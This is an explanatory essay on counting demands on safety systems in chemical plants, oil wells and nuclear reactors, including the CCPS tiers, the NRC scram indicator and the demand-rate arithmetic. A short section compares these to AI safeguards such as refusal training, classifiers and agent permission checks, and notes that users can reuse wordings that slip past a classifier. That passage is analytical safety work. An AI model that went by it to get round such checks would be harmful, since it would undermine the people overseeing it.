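# Counting demands on safety systems as a warning sign, from process plants to AI safeguards

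## What is a demand on a safety system, and why count it?

A pressure relief valve protects a tank, reactor or pipe from bursting. A spring holds it shut. If the pressure inside rises past a set limit, the fluid pushes the valve open and the excess flows away through a pipe. When the pressure drops, the spring closes the valve again, which engineers call reseating. In normal operation the valve stays shut, because a separate control system keeps the pressure well below the limit by adjusting flows, heating or cooling.

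Suppose the control system on a reactor fails and the pressure climbs. The relief valve opens, sends the excess gas through closed piping to a flare, where it burns, and closes again a minute later. Nobody is hurt and nothing leaks, so a register of injuries and spills would have no entry for the event. But the pressure control failed, and for about a minute only one spring-loaded valve kept the reactor from bursting.

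Engineers call an occasion when a safety system has to act a demand. Several industries log demands even when no harm follows. Chemical plants count how often relief valves open, nuclear regulators count emergency reactor shutdowns, and aviation authorities study the collision warnings that pilots receive. They hope a rising count will reveal weakening in the ordinary defences before an accident happens. AI developers now use safeguards that block some requests and actions, and they could count those blocks in much the same way.

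### Demands, failures and false alarms

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded in 1985, defines a safety system as equipment or a procedure that limits or ends an incident sequence. This includes relief valves, automatic shutdowns and written emergency procedures. The definition is in the glossary of its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). "Safeguard" means the same thing as "safety system".

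Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in process plants, sorts safety functions by how often demands occur but does not formally define a demand. They suggest reading the term as a predefined state or event in the process that requires a response. On this reading, a demand exists even if the safety system does nothing. The CCPS guide similarly counts every valid call on a mechanical shutdown system "whether or not the device actually responds".

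So a count of activations can be higher or lower than a count of demands. It misses failures on demand, in which the pressure passes the limit but the valve stays shut. It also includes spurious activations, in which the safety system acts although no hazardous condition exists, perhaps because a sensor reads too high. Reliability engineers keep the two apart. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, for example, lists the rate of spurious trips separately from the probability of dangerous failure. But a spurious activation of one device can cause a real demand on another. Alan King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes a gas installation where one source of demands on the overpressure protection was a trip valve that closed when it should have stayed open.

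A safety system can also work and still hurt people. In May 2018, high pressure in a reactor at the Kuraray plant in Pasadena, Texas, set off the emergency relief system, which discharged about 2,350 pounds of ethylene in under three minutes. The piping pointed sideways, towards an area where contractors were working. The gas ignited and 23 workers were injured, according to CSB's *Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems*, a safety alert from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. "Success" on demand means only that the system did its job, which here was to relieve the pressure.

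Safety professionals also sort their measures into leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators, which count harm that has occurred. Britain's Health and Safety Executive draws the line somewhat differently in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). There, a leading indicator comes from routine checks on the work that keeps a control effective, such as the percentage of critical equipment inspected on schedule. A lagging indicator comes from events in which a control failed to deliver its result, even if they caused no injury or release. By that definition, the lifted valve is a lagging indicator for the pressure control. It is also a leading indicator for a burst reactor, the event that people want to be warned about, because the valve lifts first. The CCPS guide notes that near misses could count as lagging, but that many companies use them as a substitute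 for a leading measure.

### Accident frequency as demand rate times failure probability

The case for counting demands rests on a short piece of arithmetic. The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that a safety system does not work when conditions call for it. The demand rate is the number of demands divided by some measure of exposure, here years of operation. For protection that seldom has to act, and with nothing behind it,

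accident frequency ≈ demand rate × PFD.

Suppose a relief valve faces 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years, and has a PFD of 0.01. Multiplying the two gives 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. If the valve deteriorates until it fails one time in ten, its PFD is 0.1 and the plant can expect one accident in 100 years. The plant can expect the same rate if the valve's PFD stays at 0.01 but the pressure control deteriorates until it causes one demand a year. A tenfold rise in demands raises the accident rate as much as a tenfold rise in PFD, but a maintenance team that tests only the valve will miss it.

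The formula holds only while demands are rare. King works through a protective function that breaks down once in 25 years on average (0.04 times a year), in a way that nobody notices until the next annual test or the next demand. Its average PFD is half the failure rate times the test interval, or 0.02. With 0.1 demands a year, the simple product gives one accident in 500 years. With 100 demands a year it gives two accidents a year, which is impossible, because each accident needs a broken protective function and the function breaks only once in 25 years. The better formula for a single device is

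H = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2)),

where H is the accident frequency, λ the rate of dangerous failures, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. King's figures for λ and T give these results:

| Demands per year | Simple product (accidents per year) | Corrected formula (accidents per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00195 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0397 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |

Raising the demand rate from 0.1 a year to one multiplies the danger by about eight. An increase from ten to 100 has almost no effect, because a demand soon follows any breakdown of the safety system and only the breakdown rate matters. King tells analysts to ignore the causes of the demands when they calculate risk in that range. A rising count there may still show that the pressure control is getting worse, but it no longer measures how close the plant is to an accident.

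The standards put the boundary between low and high demand at one a year, and designers mostly assume that their systems fall below it. CCPS's *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019), a bulletin for plant workers, uses the same figure. It says that safeguards should typically meet a real demand less than once a year, and that more frequent activation may point to a problem in the design of the process. The designers' assumption can be badly wrong. In King's gas installation, the project team expected another low-demand case until operations staff with experience of similar facilities estimated about 22 demands a year. I think the plainest reason to count demands is that every such risk calculation contains an assumed demand rate, and a plant can use its log of demands to find out whether that rate was right.

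Demands can also make the protection worse, so the two factors in the product are not fully independent. Relief valves, for example, may not reseat completely after they open. The 2019 CCPS bulletin describes an alumina plant where valves had leaked after earlier openings, so staff had disabled them. The pressure control was in manual mode, and the high-pressure interlock, an automatic cut-out, was bypassed. When the plant had an electrical failure in 1999, a vessel ruptured and the explosion injured 29 people.

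### Why a successful demand can reassure or alarm

When the valve lifts and reseats, it shows both that the protection works and that the pressure got higher than it ever should have.

When a valve in a safety system responds successfully to a demand, the response is evidence that the valve works, just as a passed test is. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend that plants with frequent demands count successful responses alongside their regular tests, since testing many times a year would wear out the equipment. The demand is also evidence about the layers of protection that come before the valve. The CCPS guide holds that when a safety system activates, one of the other layers has shown a weakness or a failure.

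Seeing a valve open once is weak evidence that it is a good one. A good valve, with a PFD of 0.01, opens on 99 demands in 100, and a poor one, with a PFD of 0.1, opens on 90, so one successful opening raises the odds that the valve is good by a factor of only 1.1. The same night is stronger evidence about the pressure control. If a healthy control lets through an average of 0.1 demands a year, at random, about 9% of years will contain exactly one demand, compared with about 37% for a deteriorated control that lets through an average of one a year. A single demand in a year therefore raises the odds that the control has deteriorated by a factor of about four.

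A long run of successes is stronger evidence. After 22 correct openings in a row, the odds in favour of the good valve have risen about eightfold. But 22 openings in a year also suggest that the plant's pressure control is poor.

A demand rate is a warning sign when it has moved away from its usual level or from the level the designers assumed. One extra lift is weak evidence of a problem, since a site with 100 such valves and healthy controls should expect ten lifts a year and could easily see eleven.

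Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses to be successes and so feel safer about the situation. *Interpreting near misses*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), reports research finding that people are much more likely to be reassured than alarmed by a near miss. It also describes a distinction from the same group of researchers between "resilient" near misses, in which people believe good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which they believe luck did.

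The lifted valve fits this research imperfectly. Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, but engineers installed the valve to avert failure, and with a PFD of 0.01 it will work 99 times in 100. That justifies some reassurance, but it would be a mistake to trust the valve instead of investigating the pressure control. CCPS's *Near-misses predict future incidents*, a 2026 bulletin, calls near misses a generally good indicator of conditions that could lead to a severe incident, but it offers no figures, and separate evidence is needed to show whether demand counts predict accidents.

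### The layers around an AI model

AI developers also protect their systems in layers. They train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. This trained refusal is the inner layer, and it is part of the model's behaviour rather than a separate device.

The outer layers are separate from the model. A safeguard classifier is a program that rates text as harmful or acceptable and blocks what it rates as harmful. Developers can place one on the input side to screen requests and another on the output side to screen the model's answers.

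An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or use websites. Permission checks compare each step with what the agent is allowed to do, and can block the step or ask a person for approval. Network limits restrict which outside computers the agent can reach, or cut it off from the internet. An agent's attempt to delete a database is a blocked action if a permission check stops it.

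In an AI system, trained refusal corresponds to the reactor's pressure control, and the output classifier corresponds to the relief valve. Suppose the classifier blocks an answer that contains working instructions for a nerve agent. The model has already written the instructions, so trained refusal failed and only the classifier stopped them from reaching the user.

The arithmetic applies less well to AI classifiers. King's accident frequency has a ceiling because a broken valve stays broken until somebody finds out, and one breakdown leads to at most one accident. A classifier that misses one harmful request in 100 keeps working between misses. If each request has the same independent chance of getting through, misses keep rising in proportion to requests, from about 100 in 10,000 harmful requests to about 1,000 in 100,000. A developer would then have reason to care about the demand rate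 even at volumes where a chemical engineer could ignore it. Real misses may well not be independent, since a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

A more basic difficulty is that blocked requests and blocked actions may not carry the same information as a lifted valve. To do so, they would have to show that a real hazard was present and that a defence in front of the safeguard had let it through. A second gauge can confirm a pressure reading, but a classifier's block records only that a program rated some text as harmful. Pressure also rises because equipment fails or somebody errs, whereas people send harmful requests on purpose, and the number of requests can change overnight with no change in the model.

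## What do oil, gas and chemical plants count as a demand?

Process plants have written rules for what counts as a demand. The rules grew out of a March 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel investigated, and both recommended better measures of process safety that the whole industry could share. Companies usually watched injury rates, but these mostly reflect falls, cuts and other everyday accidents, so they are a poor guide to whether a plant is close to an explosion.

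CCPS began work on common definitions in 2006 and published them in December 2007. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that also writes many of the oil industry's technical standards, built on them in its Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) in April 2010. Users then asked for more guidance on the indicators for events short of a serious release, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. CCPS keeps its own guide consistent with the third edition of RP 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021), so a plant can classify a release with either document.

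### The four tiers

RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers, with actual harm at the top and the condition of the plant's management at the bottom.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps someone off work, an official evacuation of the neighbourhood, fire damage of $100,000 or more, a large leak |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious recordable injury, fire damage of $2,500 to $100,000, a medium-sized leak |
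| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve lifts, an automatic shutdown acts, a small leak |
| 4 | The state of management systems | Audit findings, overdue tests, results of safety surveys |

"Large" and "medium" depend on the chemical. Each hazard class has a threshold quantity, which applies to the amount that escapes within any one hour.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each facility. Even the public counts depend on how the tiers are defined. The 2021 revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and removed spills of moderately corrosive ones from both. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events, even if plants spill as much as before.

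Tier 3 has four main categories, and CCPS invites companies to add others that suit their operations. The first is exceeding a safe operating limit, such as filling a tank past its maximum safe level. The second is an inspection result outside acceptable limits, such as a pipe wall that has corroded too thin. The third is a leak too small for Tier 2, and the fourth is a demand on a safety system.

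A plant's Tier 3 total therefore includes events that are not demands. If a plant finds twenty thin pipes and two valves lift, it records 22 Tier 3 events, but only the two valve lifts are demands on its last defences. The families can also overlap. If the level in a tank passes its safe limit and keeps rising until an automatic cut-off closes the inlet, one upset has produced both an excursion and a demand. A plant that wants a demand rate has to count demands separately.

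### Relief valves and automatic shutdowns

*Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017), a presentation by a safety engineer at Honeywell, uses the example of a vessel with two safety systems. The ordinary controls hold the vessel at 3 bar. If the pressure reaches 3.75 bar, an automatic trip closes the inlet. If it reaches 4 bar, a relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare. The vessel's maximum working pressure is 5 bar.

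Suppose a control valve sticks open and the pressure climbs to 3.75 bar. The trip closes the inlet and the pressure falls. That is a Tier 3 event, because the controls failed and a safety system had to act. If the trip also fails, the pressure rises to 4 bar and places a demand on the relief valve.

CCPS counts a demand when the pressure reaches a relief valve's trigger point, whether or not the valve opens. The same goes for a rupture disc, a thin sheet that bursts at a set pressure to let gas out.

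A relief valve's discharge can also move an event from Tier 3 to Tier 1 or 2. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) classifies every discharge from a relief device as a loss of containment, because the release is unplanned. The discharge reaches Tier 1 or 2 on quantity only if the amount exceeds the threshold and the discharge has one of four effects: liquid rains out of the gas, the discharge reaches a potentially unsafe place, people on site have to shelter or leave, or the authorities take a measure such as closing a road. Goteti's slides simplify this by assigning the discharge to Tier 1 or 2 according to the quantity of gas alone.

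As a result, the Tier 3 count leaves out some of the worst demands. The 2018 discharge at Kuraray's plant in Texas was a demand on a relief system that worked, but it injured 23 workers, so it would belong in one of the upper tiers. A full count of pressure control failures would need to include such cases as well.

A safety instrumented system is electronic protection made up of sensors, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and a final element such as a shut-off valve. CCPS counts an activation when the system detects a reading outside the acceptable range, as when a high-pressure interlock stops the reaction in a polyethylene reactor. CCPS also counts each time the system fails to work as designed when a demand arises.

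For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS counts every valid signal as a demand, even if the device fails to respond. Without that rule, a broken shutdown system would improve the plant's figures, because a device that failed on all five demands in a year would score zero, while one that worked every time would score five.

CCPS leaves out mechanical shutdowns that protect only equipment and have no role in preventing a release. For example, a plant would count a trip that protects a pump's bearings if hot bearings could wreck the pump's seal and spill petrol, but not if the worst result would be a ruined pump. Somebody therefore has to work out what would happen if the trip failed before the plant starts counting.

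The exclusion keeps the count focused on fires, explosions and toxic releases, but it also discards some information about the controls. A badly tuned control loop might stop a machine every week without threatening a leak, and none of those stops would appear in Tier 3.

### Spurious trips, tests and several valves at once

If the pressure sensor in Goteti's vessel drifts and reads 3.8 bar when the true pressure is 3 bar, the trip closes the inlet even though the pressure is normal. CCPS has no explicit rule for spurious trips like this. Its phrase "valid signal" seems to exclude this one, but CCPS uses that phrase for mechanical shutdowns. For electronic systems, it refers to a detected reading outside the acceptable range, and the faulty reading is outside that range. Two careful plants could therefore disagree on whether to log this trip as a demand.

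Leaving a false trip out of the demand rate makes more sense, since the pressure control worked. The plant should still log it, because a false trip can put a real demand on another safety system, as in King's gas installation. To tell a false trip from a real demand, an engineer has to compare the sensor with a second gauge or with the process records. A plant that skips this step will count activations as demands.

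In a proof test, a technician simulates high pressure and checks that the shut-off valve closes. This is not a demand, because the process did not need protection. A test counts as a near miss on CCPS's list only if it uncovers a failure, which CCPS puts under weaknesses in management systems. Its examples include an emergency shutdown valve that jammed open because its Teflon lining had slowly deformed, and an emergency vent pipe completely blocked by iron scale. Failures like these raise the PFD, while the demand count concerns the other factor in the accident formula.

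The same CCPS group includes any upset that occurs while an interlock is bypassed, even though the upset is clearly a demand that the interlock could not respond to.

A single upset can also lift several relief valves. The CCPS guide's chapter on Tier 3 has no rule for this, but for inspections it counts a corroded vessel as one event, however many thin spots the inspectors measure. By analogy, a power failure that lifts three valves would be one event, because the ordinary defences broke down once. For someone studying the valves, it is three demands, and three successes if all of them opened. Plants can serve both purposes by recording the number of upsets and the number of lifts. A plant that records only lifts may mistake a single upset for a long decline in its ordinary defences.

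### Counting in oil and gas wells

The rules above suit refineries, where engineers know what is in each vessel, but drilling crews work with rock that may hold gas at unexpected pressure. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) adapts RP 754 to exploration and production, or upstream work, in its Report 456. The report's third edition, *Process safety* (2023), incorporates API's 2021 revisions.

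*The new IOGP 456 3rd Ed* (Malaspina, 2024), a presentation for IOGP's process safety subcommittee, describes the main adaptations. Containment includes the steel casing that lines the well and the valves at the top. Equipment for well operations counts as part of the process only while it is connected to the well. IOGP also replaced "drilling" with "well operations" because some people had taken "drilling" to exclude later jobs, such as lowering tools into a finished well on a wire, and might not have reported releases from them.

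The upstream counterpart of a lifted relief valve is a kick, in which fluid from the rock pushes into the well. The crew can respond by closing the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves at the top of the well. IOGP counts a kick in Tier 1 or 2 only if material escapes above ground, above the seabed or onto the rig floor. If the crew closes the well in time, the kick is therefore a demand but not a reportable release. IOGP classifies such well control incidents separately.

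The third edition contains 112 examples of how to classify an event, up from 74 in the second. That suggests the definitions alone left a lot of room for disagreement, even about releases, which are easier to recognise than demands.

### Why plants do not compare their Tier 3 counts

Companies can compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 records using a standard rate, which is the number of events divided by hours worked and multiplied by 200,000. This is roughly the number of events per 100 full-time workers per year. CCPS offers no such rate for Tier 3, which it calls "too facility-specific for benchmarking".

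Goteti's vessel shows why. His calculation assumes that the pressure control fails once in ten years. In the original design only the relief valve stands behind it, so the valve should face one demand in ten years. Then the engineers add the trip at 3.75 bar, with a PFD of 0.044. The relief valve now faces a demand only when the controls and the trip both fail, about once in 227 years:

0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0044 demands a year.

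Two plants with equally unreliable controls could report very different numbers of relief valve lifts because one has an extra trip. A lift at that plant also shows that two defences have failed, whereas a lift at the simpler plant shows that one has.

Trip settings cause a similar problem. If one plant sets its trip at 3.5 bar and another at 3.75, small pressure swings will set off the first plant's trip more often. That plant will report more demands, although each one happens further below the pressure that could burst the vessel. If plants were ranked by their number of demands, the more cautious plant would rank lower, and the easiest way to improve its rank would be to raise the trip setting.

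Hours worked would also be a poor measure of exposure, because the pressure on a relief valve doesn't depend on how many people work at the site. Years of operation per valve would be better, but would not remove the differences in design.

So plants mostly compare themselves with their own past. CCPS treats a large or growing number of near misses as a warning sign to act on before a serious release, though more reports can also mean that staff have become better at reporting. Whether Tier 3 counts predict Tier 1 events is an empirical question. CCPS recommends deciding how deeply to investigate an event by what could have happened as well as by what did. For example, if a relief valve on a steam line and one on a tank of toxic gas each lift once, the second event deserves more of the engineers' time.

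CCPS also wants plants to trace near misses back to weaknesses in the management system. If three trips in a year all followed rushed maintenance, the plant needs to fix the cause of the rush as well as the three control valves. CCPS suggests checking that the tiers form a pyramid, with far fewer Tier 1 events than Tier 3 or Tier 4 events. A site with several serious releases and hardly any Tier 3 entries probably has a recording problem, since serious releases rarely happen without a demand on some safety system.

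### Comparing actual demands with the design assumption

In Goteti's scheme, the figures also go back to the teams that carried out the plant's risk assessment, so the teams can check the demand rates they assumed.

The standard IEC 61511 requires this comparison. Before engineers build a safety instrumented function, such as the trip on Goteti's vessel, they write down what it must do and how reliable it must be, which depends on the demand rate they expect. The clause on these written requirements covers demand rates, as the safety consultant Marszal discusses in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*. Once the plant is running, the standard requires the operator to assess the actual demand rate on each function and check it against the rate assumed in the risk assessment.

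In Goteti's example, the team expects 0.1 demands a year and will accept one serious injury in 10,000 years. The protection must therefore stop all but one in 1,000 of the dangerous pressure rises. The trip has a PFD of 0.044 and the relief valve one of 0.01, so if they fail independently, both fail on 0.00044 of demands. At 0.1 demands a year, the calculated injury rate is 0.000044 a year, or one in about 22,700 years, which is less than half the rate the team will accept.

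Suppose that in the first three years the trip faces four real demands. The team expected 0.3 in that time. If demands arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing four or more is

P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²/2 + 0.3³/6) ≈ 0.0003.

That is less than one in 3,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Smaller counts are harder to interpret:

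| Demands seen in three years | Chance of at least that many if 0.1 a year is right | Observed rate (demands per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.33 |

One demand in three years is unremarkable. Two on a single vessel would justify a closer look, but at a site with 200 such trips, about seven would reach two demands in that time on average, even if every assumption is correct. Four demands on one trip would stand out even at a site that size.

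The observed rate of 1.33 demands a year is about thirteen times the assumed one. If the PFDs are unchanged, simply multiplying demand rate by PFD gives an accident frequency about thirteen times the design figure. The plant can expect one serious injury in about 1,700 years instead of one in 22,700, which is nearly six times the frequency the team was willing to accept.

A factor of thirteen is somewhat too high for this vessel, because the trip faces more than one demand a year. That is outside the low-demand range, where multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure works well. With the two-year test interval that Goteti assumes, King's corrected formula gives an injury frequency about seven times the design figure. That is one injury in roughly 3,100 years, still three times the plant's target frequency.

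The observed rate is uncertain too. Four events in three years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate between about 0.4 and 3.4 a year. Even the low end is more than three times the rate the team assumed.

Testing the trip more often, once a year, would still leave the injury frequency at more than twice the target with either formula. The plant could add another layer of protection, but it would be better to find out why the pressure keeps rising, because repairing a control valve could bring the demand rate back towards 0.1 and would also reduce wear on the trip.

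The engineers should check the dates of the four trips before they do any of this. If all four happened during one botched start-up, the demands were not independent and the Poisson calculation does not apply. In that case the plant has had one upset in three years, which has about a one-in-four chance of happening if the original assumption is right. The start-up procedure may need attention, but the log would not be evidence that the control system is failing month after month.

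A record with no demands is much weaker evidence. If the true rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of three years without a demand is 74%. If it is one a year, ten times the assumed rate, the chance is still 5%. A single vessel would have to run for 30 years without a demand before its owner could rule out a rate above 0.1 with 95% confidence. Thirty vessels could provide the same evidence in one year, but only if their controls, settings and operating conditions are similar.

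## What have counts of unplanned reactor shutdowns shown?

The roughly 95 nuclear reactors in the United States are more alike than most chemical plants, so their records are easier to pool. Since 2000, their owners have all reported unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor, to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter.

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. In a scram, control rods drop or shoot into the core and absorb the neutrons, so the reaction stops. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, which the plant has to keep removing.

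On 13 August 2026, three control rods dropped into the core of Unit 1 at the St. Lucie plant in Florida while the reactor was at full power. The operators shut it down by hand, according to WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026). Every other system responded normally, and the plant removed the decay heat by sending steam to its condenser.

A scram therefore means that something went wrong and placed a demand on the shutdown system, and it creates a second demand, on the cooling systems. The NRC is mainly interested in the second demand. It uses the scram rate to estimate how often a plant suffers an initiating event, an upset that could lead to a reactor accident if the later defences failed.

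### What goes into the count

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, maintains the counting rules with the NRC in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013, since revised). The rules count scrams caused by spurious signals, whereas CCPS's rules don't specify whether to count such cases. Counting them makes sense for the NRC's purpose, because a false signal also shuts the reactor down, and the cooling then has to work.

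Manual scrams count as well, though some industry representatives worried that this could make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down. In early 2026, operators at the Columbia plant in Washington state shut down the reactor after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. The reactor would have shut down automatically if they had not acted, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Northwest’s only nuclear power plant shut down after problem detected*. A count of only automatic scrams would have left out this shutdown.

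The rules leave out scrams planned as part of a test, scrams that complete a normal shutdown from low power, and shutdowns ahead of an external threat, such as a tornado heading for the power lines. A dropped rod is not a scram, so at St. Lucie only the operators' shutdown counts.

This measure counts activations, so like any such count it doesn't directly record a demand that the safety system fails to meet. If a reactor passed a trip limit and the rods failed to move, the event would be counted only when the operators stopped the reaction some other way, such as by injecting boron. It would then add one to the total, like any other scram.

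### The formula and its thresholds

The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

value = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours.

Critical hours are the hours in which the reactor's chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor that runs for 80% of a year is critical for about 7,000 hours, so the number of scrams per 7,000 critical hours is roughly the number in a typical year of operation.

Four scrams in 8,000 critical hours is a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 critical hours (4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000), which is above the NRC's lowest threshold of 3. With one fewer scram, the rate would be 2.6.

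The formula can give misleadingly high values when a reactor has been off for most of the year, because a single event in a short period looks frequent. One scram in 2,300 critical hours gives 3.04, and one in 1,000 gives 7. The guideline therefore shows no value below 2,400 critical hours, although the plant still reports the scram. At 2,400 hours one scram gives 2.9, so a single scram cannot take a reactor over the threshold.

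The NRC gives each band a colour:

| Value | Colour | What the NRC takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | Green | Normal performance, which the owner can manage under routine inspection |
| Above 3 | White | Outside the normal range but acceptable; the NRC may inspect more |
| Above 6 | Yellow | A significant reduction in safety margin; the NRC has to act |
| Above 25 | Red | An unacceptable loss of safety margin |

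NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains the two different bases for these thresholds. The threshold of 3 is statistical. The NRC took the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a round number that about 95% of plants stayed under. It decided against the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised the limit for everybody.

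The thresholds of 6 and 25 come from risk models of particular plants. Analysts raised the scram rate in these models and calculated the change in core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which the fuel is seriously damaged. The threshold of 6 corresponds to an increase of one such accident per 100,000 reactor-years, and the threshold of 25 to an increase of one per 10,000.

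These figures give a rough estimate of the chance that a scram leads to core damage. If an ordinary reactor had about one scram a year at the time, five more a year added 0.00001 core damage accidents a year, or two in a million for each extra scram. The limit of 25 gives about four in a million. In the accident formula, this chance takes the place of the PFD for all the equipment that has to cool the core after a scram. It is so small that a reactor could have several scrams a year without much effect on the calculated risk. So a value of 3.5 is a reason to ask what is going wrong at a plant, but it is hardly a sign that an accident is near.

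The NRC applies the same limits to every reactor, even though it accepts that a given value can mean very different changes in risk at different plants. CCPS declined to benchmark Tier 3 counts for much the same reason. Common limits are easier to justify for scrams because a scram is a single, conspicuous event and the NRC treats the result as a cue for inspection.

### The test on 17 plants

Before it adopted the indicators, the NRC checked whether they would have picked out the plants that it already thought were badly run. Its senior managers had been sorting plants into groups, and the test used 17 reactors from four of them:

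| Managers' rating | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Superior | Callaway, Vogtle 1 and 2 |
| Average | Davis-Besse, Point Beach 1 and 2, Three Mile Island 1 |
| Declining | Cooper, D.C. Cook 1 and 2, Hope Creek |
| Watch list | Crystal River, Indian Point 3, Maine Yankee, Millstone 1, 2 and 3 |

Together, the indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones, but they did less well with average plants. Some poorly rated plants had design problems or other problems that no valid indicator covered, and the NRC expected its inspectors to find those.

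Of the indicators in the set, unplanned power changes and safety system failures followed the managers' judgements most closely, more so than scrams. An unplanned power change is a swing of more than 20% of full power that a plant has to begin within 72 hours of discovering a problem. A safety system failure is an event or condition that by itself prevented, or could have prevented, a safety function. In an earlier industry test on 16 plants, most of the insights also came from safety system failures and power swings.

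One plausible reason is that smaller problems are more common, so they give a usable count sooner. The NRC considers both measures leading indicators of scrams and other more serious events. But they are harder to define. In 2026, after power at the Hatch plant in Georgia settled just short of a 20% change, the industry asked the NRC whether the later drift in power should count towards the 20%.

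The test was limited because it measured agreement with managers' opinions and did not consider accidents. The managers had probably also seen some of the same data, since the NRC's earlier programme counted automatic scrams and safety system failures and used the results in decisions about individual plants. This may explain some of the agreement. The test also included only three superior plants, two of them at the same site, so it gave little information about how often the indicators would raise a false alarm.

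### Complicated scrams

The St. Lucie operators described their shutdown as uncomplicated. The NRC has a companion indicator for complicated scrams. A plant uses a flow chart to check six things, including whether the reaction was properly controlled, whether the emergency electrical supply had power, whether emergency cooling water had to start, and whether the main feedwater was available. If a reactor has more than one complicated scram in four quarters, its indicator turns white.

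Like the lift of a relief valve behind an automatic trip, a complicated scram shows that more than one thing went wrong.

The indicator dates from 2007, when it replaced one that counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC tested it on events from 2003 to 2006 that it had already judged significant. The indicator identified every event that involved a scram and had enough information to classify. On scram data from 1995 to 2000, it would have rated about 5% of the industry white.

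The indicator for complicated scrams has no yellow or red band, because the NRC could not directly link the number of these scrams to core damage frequency. The white threshold only identifies plants that differ from the rest of the industry.

In April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed dropping the indicator for complicated scrams. Riti (2026) argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that it adds no events, since the main indicator already counts every complicated scram. The paper adds that the indicator has no risk-based thresholds and that NRC inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram. It also argues that the flow chart fits some designs badly, such as newer reactors whose emergency cooling works without pumps, and that plant operators keep asking what it means. Four of the eight formal questions about the indicators sent to the NRC since the start of 2022 concerned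 this indicator.

Counting complicated scrams separately can add information that the total count lacks. Two reactors with two scrams each have the same total, but if both scrams at one of them were complicated, that reactor probably has a problem with its backup equipment that the total does not show. The indicator's lack of risk-based thresholds is weak evidence against it, because the indicators for unplanned power changes and safety system failures have no such thresholds either, and they did best in the test on 17 plants.

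A better argument is that inspections already cover complicated scrams, which are rare and obvious. By the time a reactor has had two in a year, inspectors have looked at both. The indicator's remaining benefit is a public record that anyone can compare across plants, but Riti doesn't give that much weight.

The NRC appears not to have ruled on the proposal. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records only that the NRC "acknowledged receipt" at a meeting on 23 April. By then the staff had dropped a plan to revise all the indicators together and intended to review them one by one. Indicators were on the agenda again in July, but the notice, NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026), mentions no decision on complicated scrams.

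### Thirty years of falling counts

US reactors had 285 unplanned scrams in 1988, 138 in 1996, 92 in 2000 and 48 in 2019, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The present indicator cannot have caused most of the fall, which came before it existed. The institute points to better equipment management, including work on single points of failure, where one broken part can shut down the reactor.

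The newest official comparison is in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) by Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations (not the Alan King whose demand formulas appeared earlier). He reports that the yearly average of unplanned shutdowns since 2020 is roughly half that of the programme's first five years, with a slight rise towards 2024. The institute's figures average 91 a year for 2000 to 2004, so the recent average must be around 45.

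That is about one scram per reactor every two years. If reactors are critical a little over 90% of the time, the indicator now averages about 0.4 per 7,000 hours, down from roughly 0.8 in the early 2000s, while its lowest threshold is still 3.

This leaves the indicator with little power to pick out a plant that is getting worse. A reactor that runs all year needs four scrams to cross the threshold. If scrams arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chances are as follows:

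| True scram rate (per year) | Chance of four or more in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (today's average) | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 57% |

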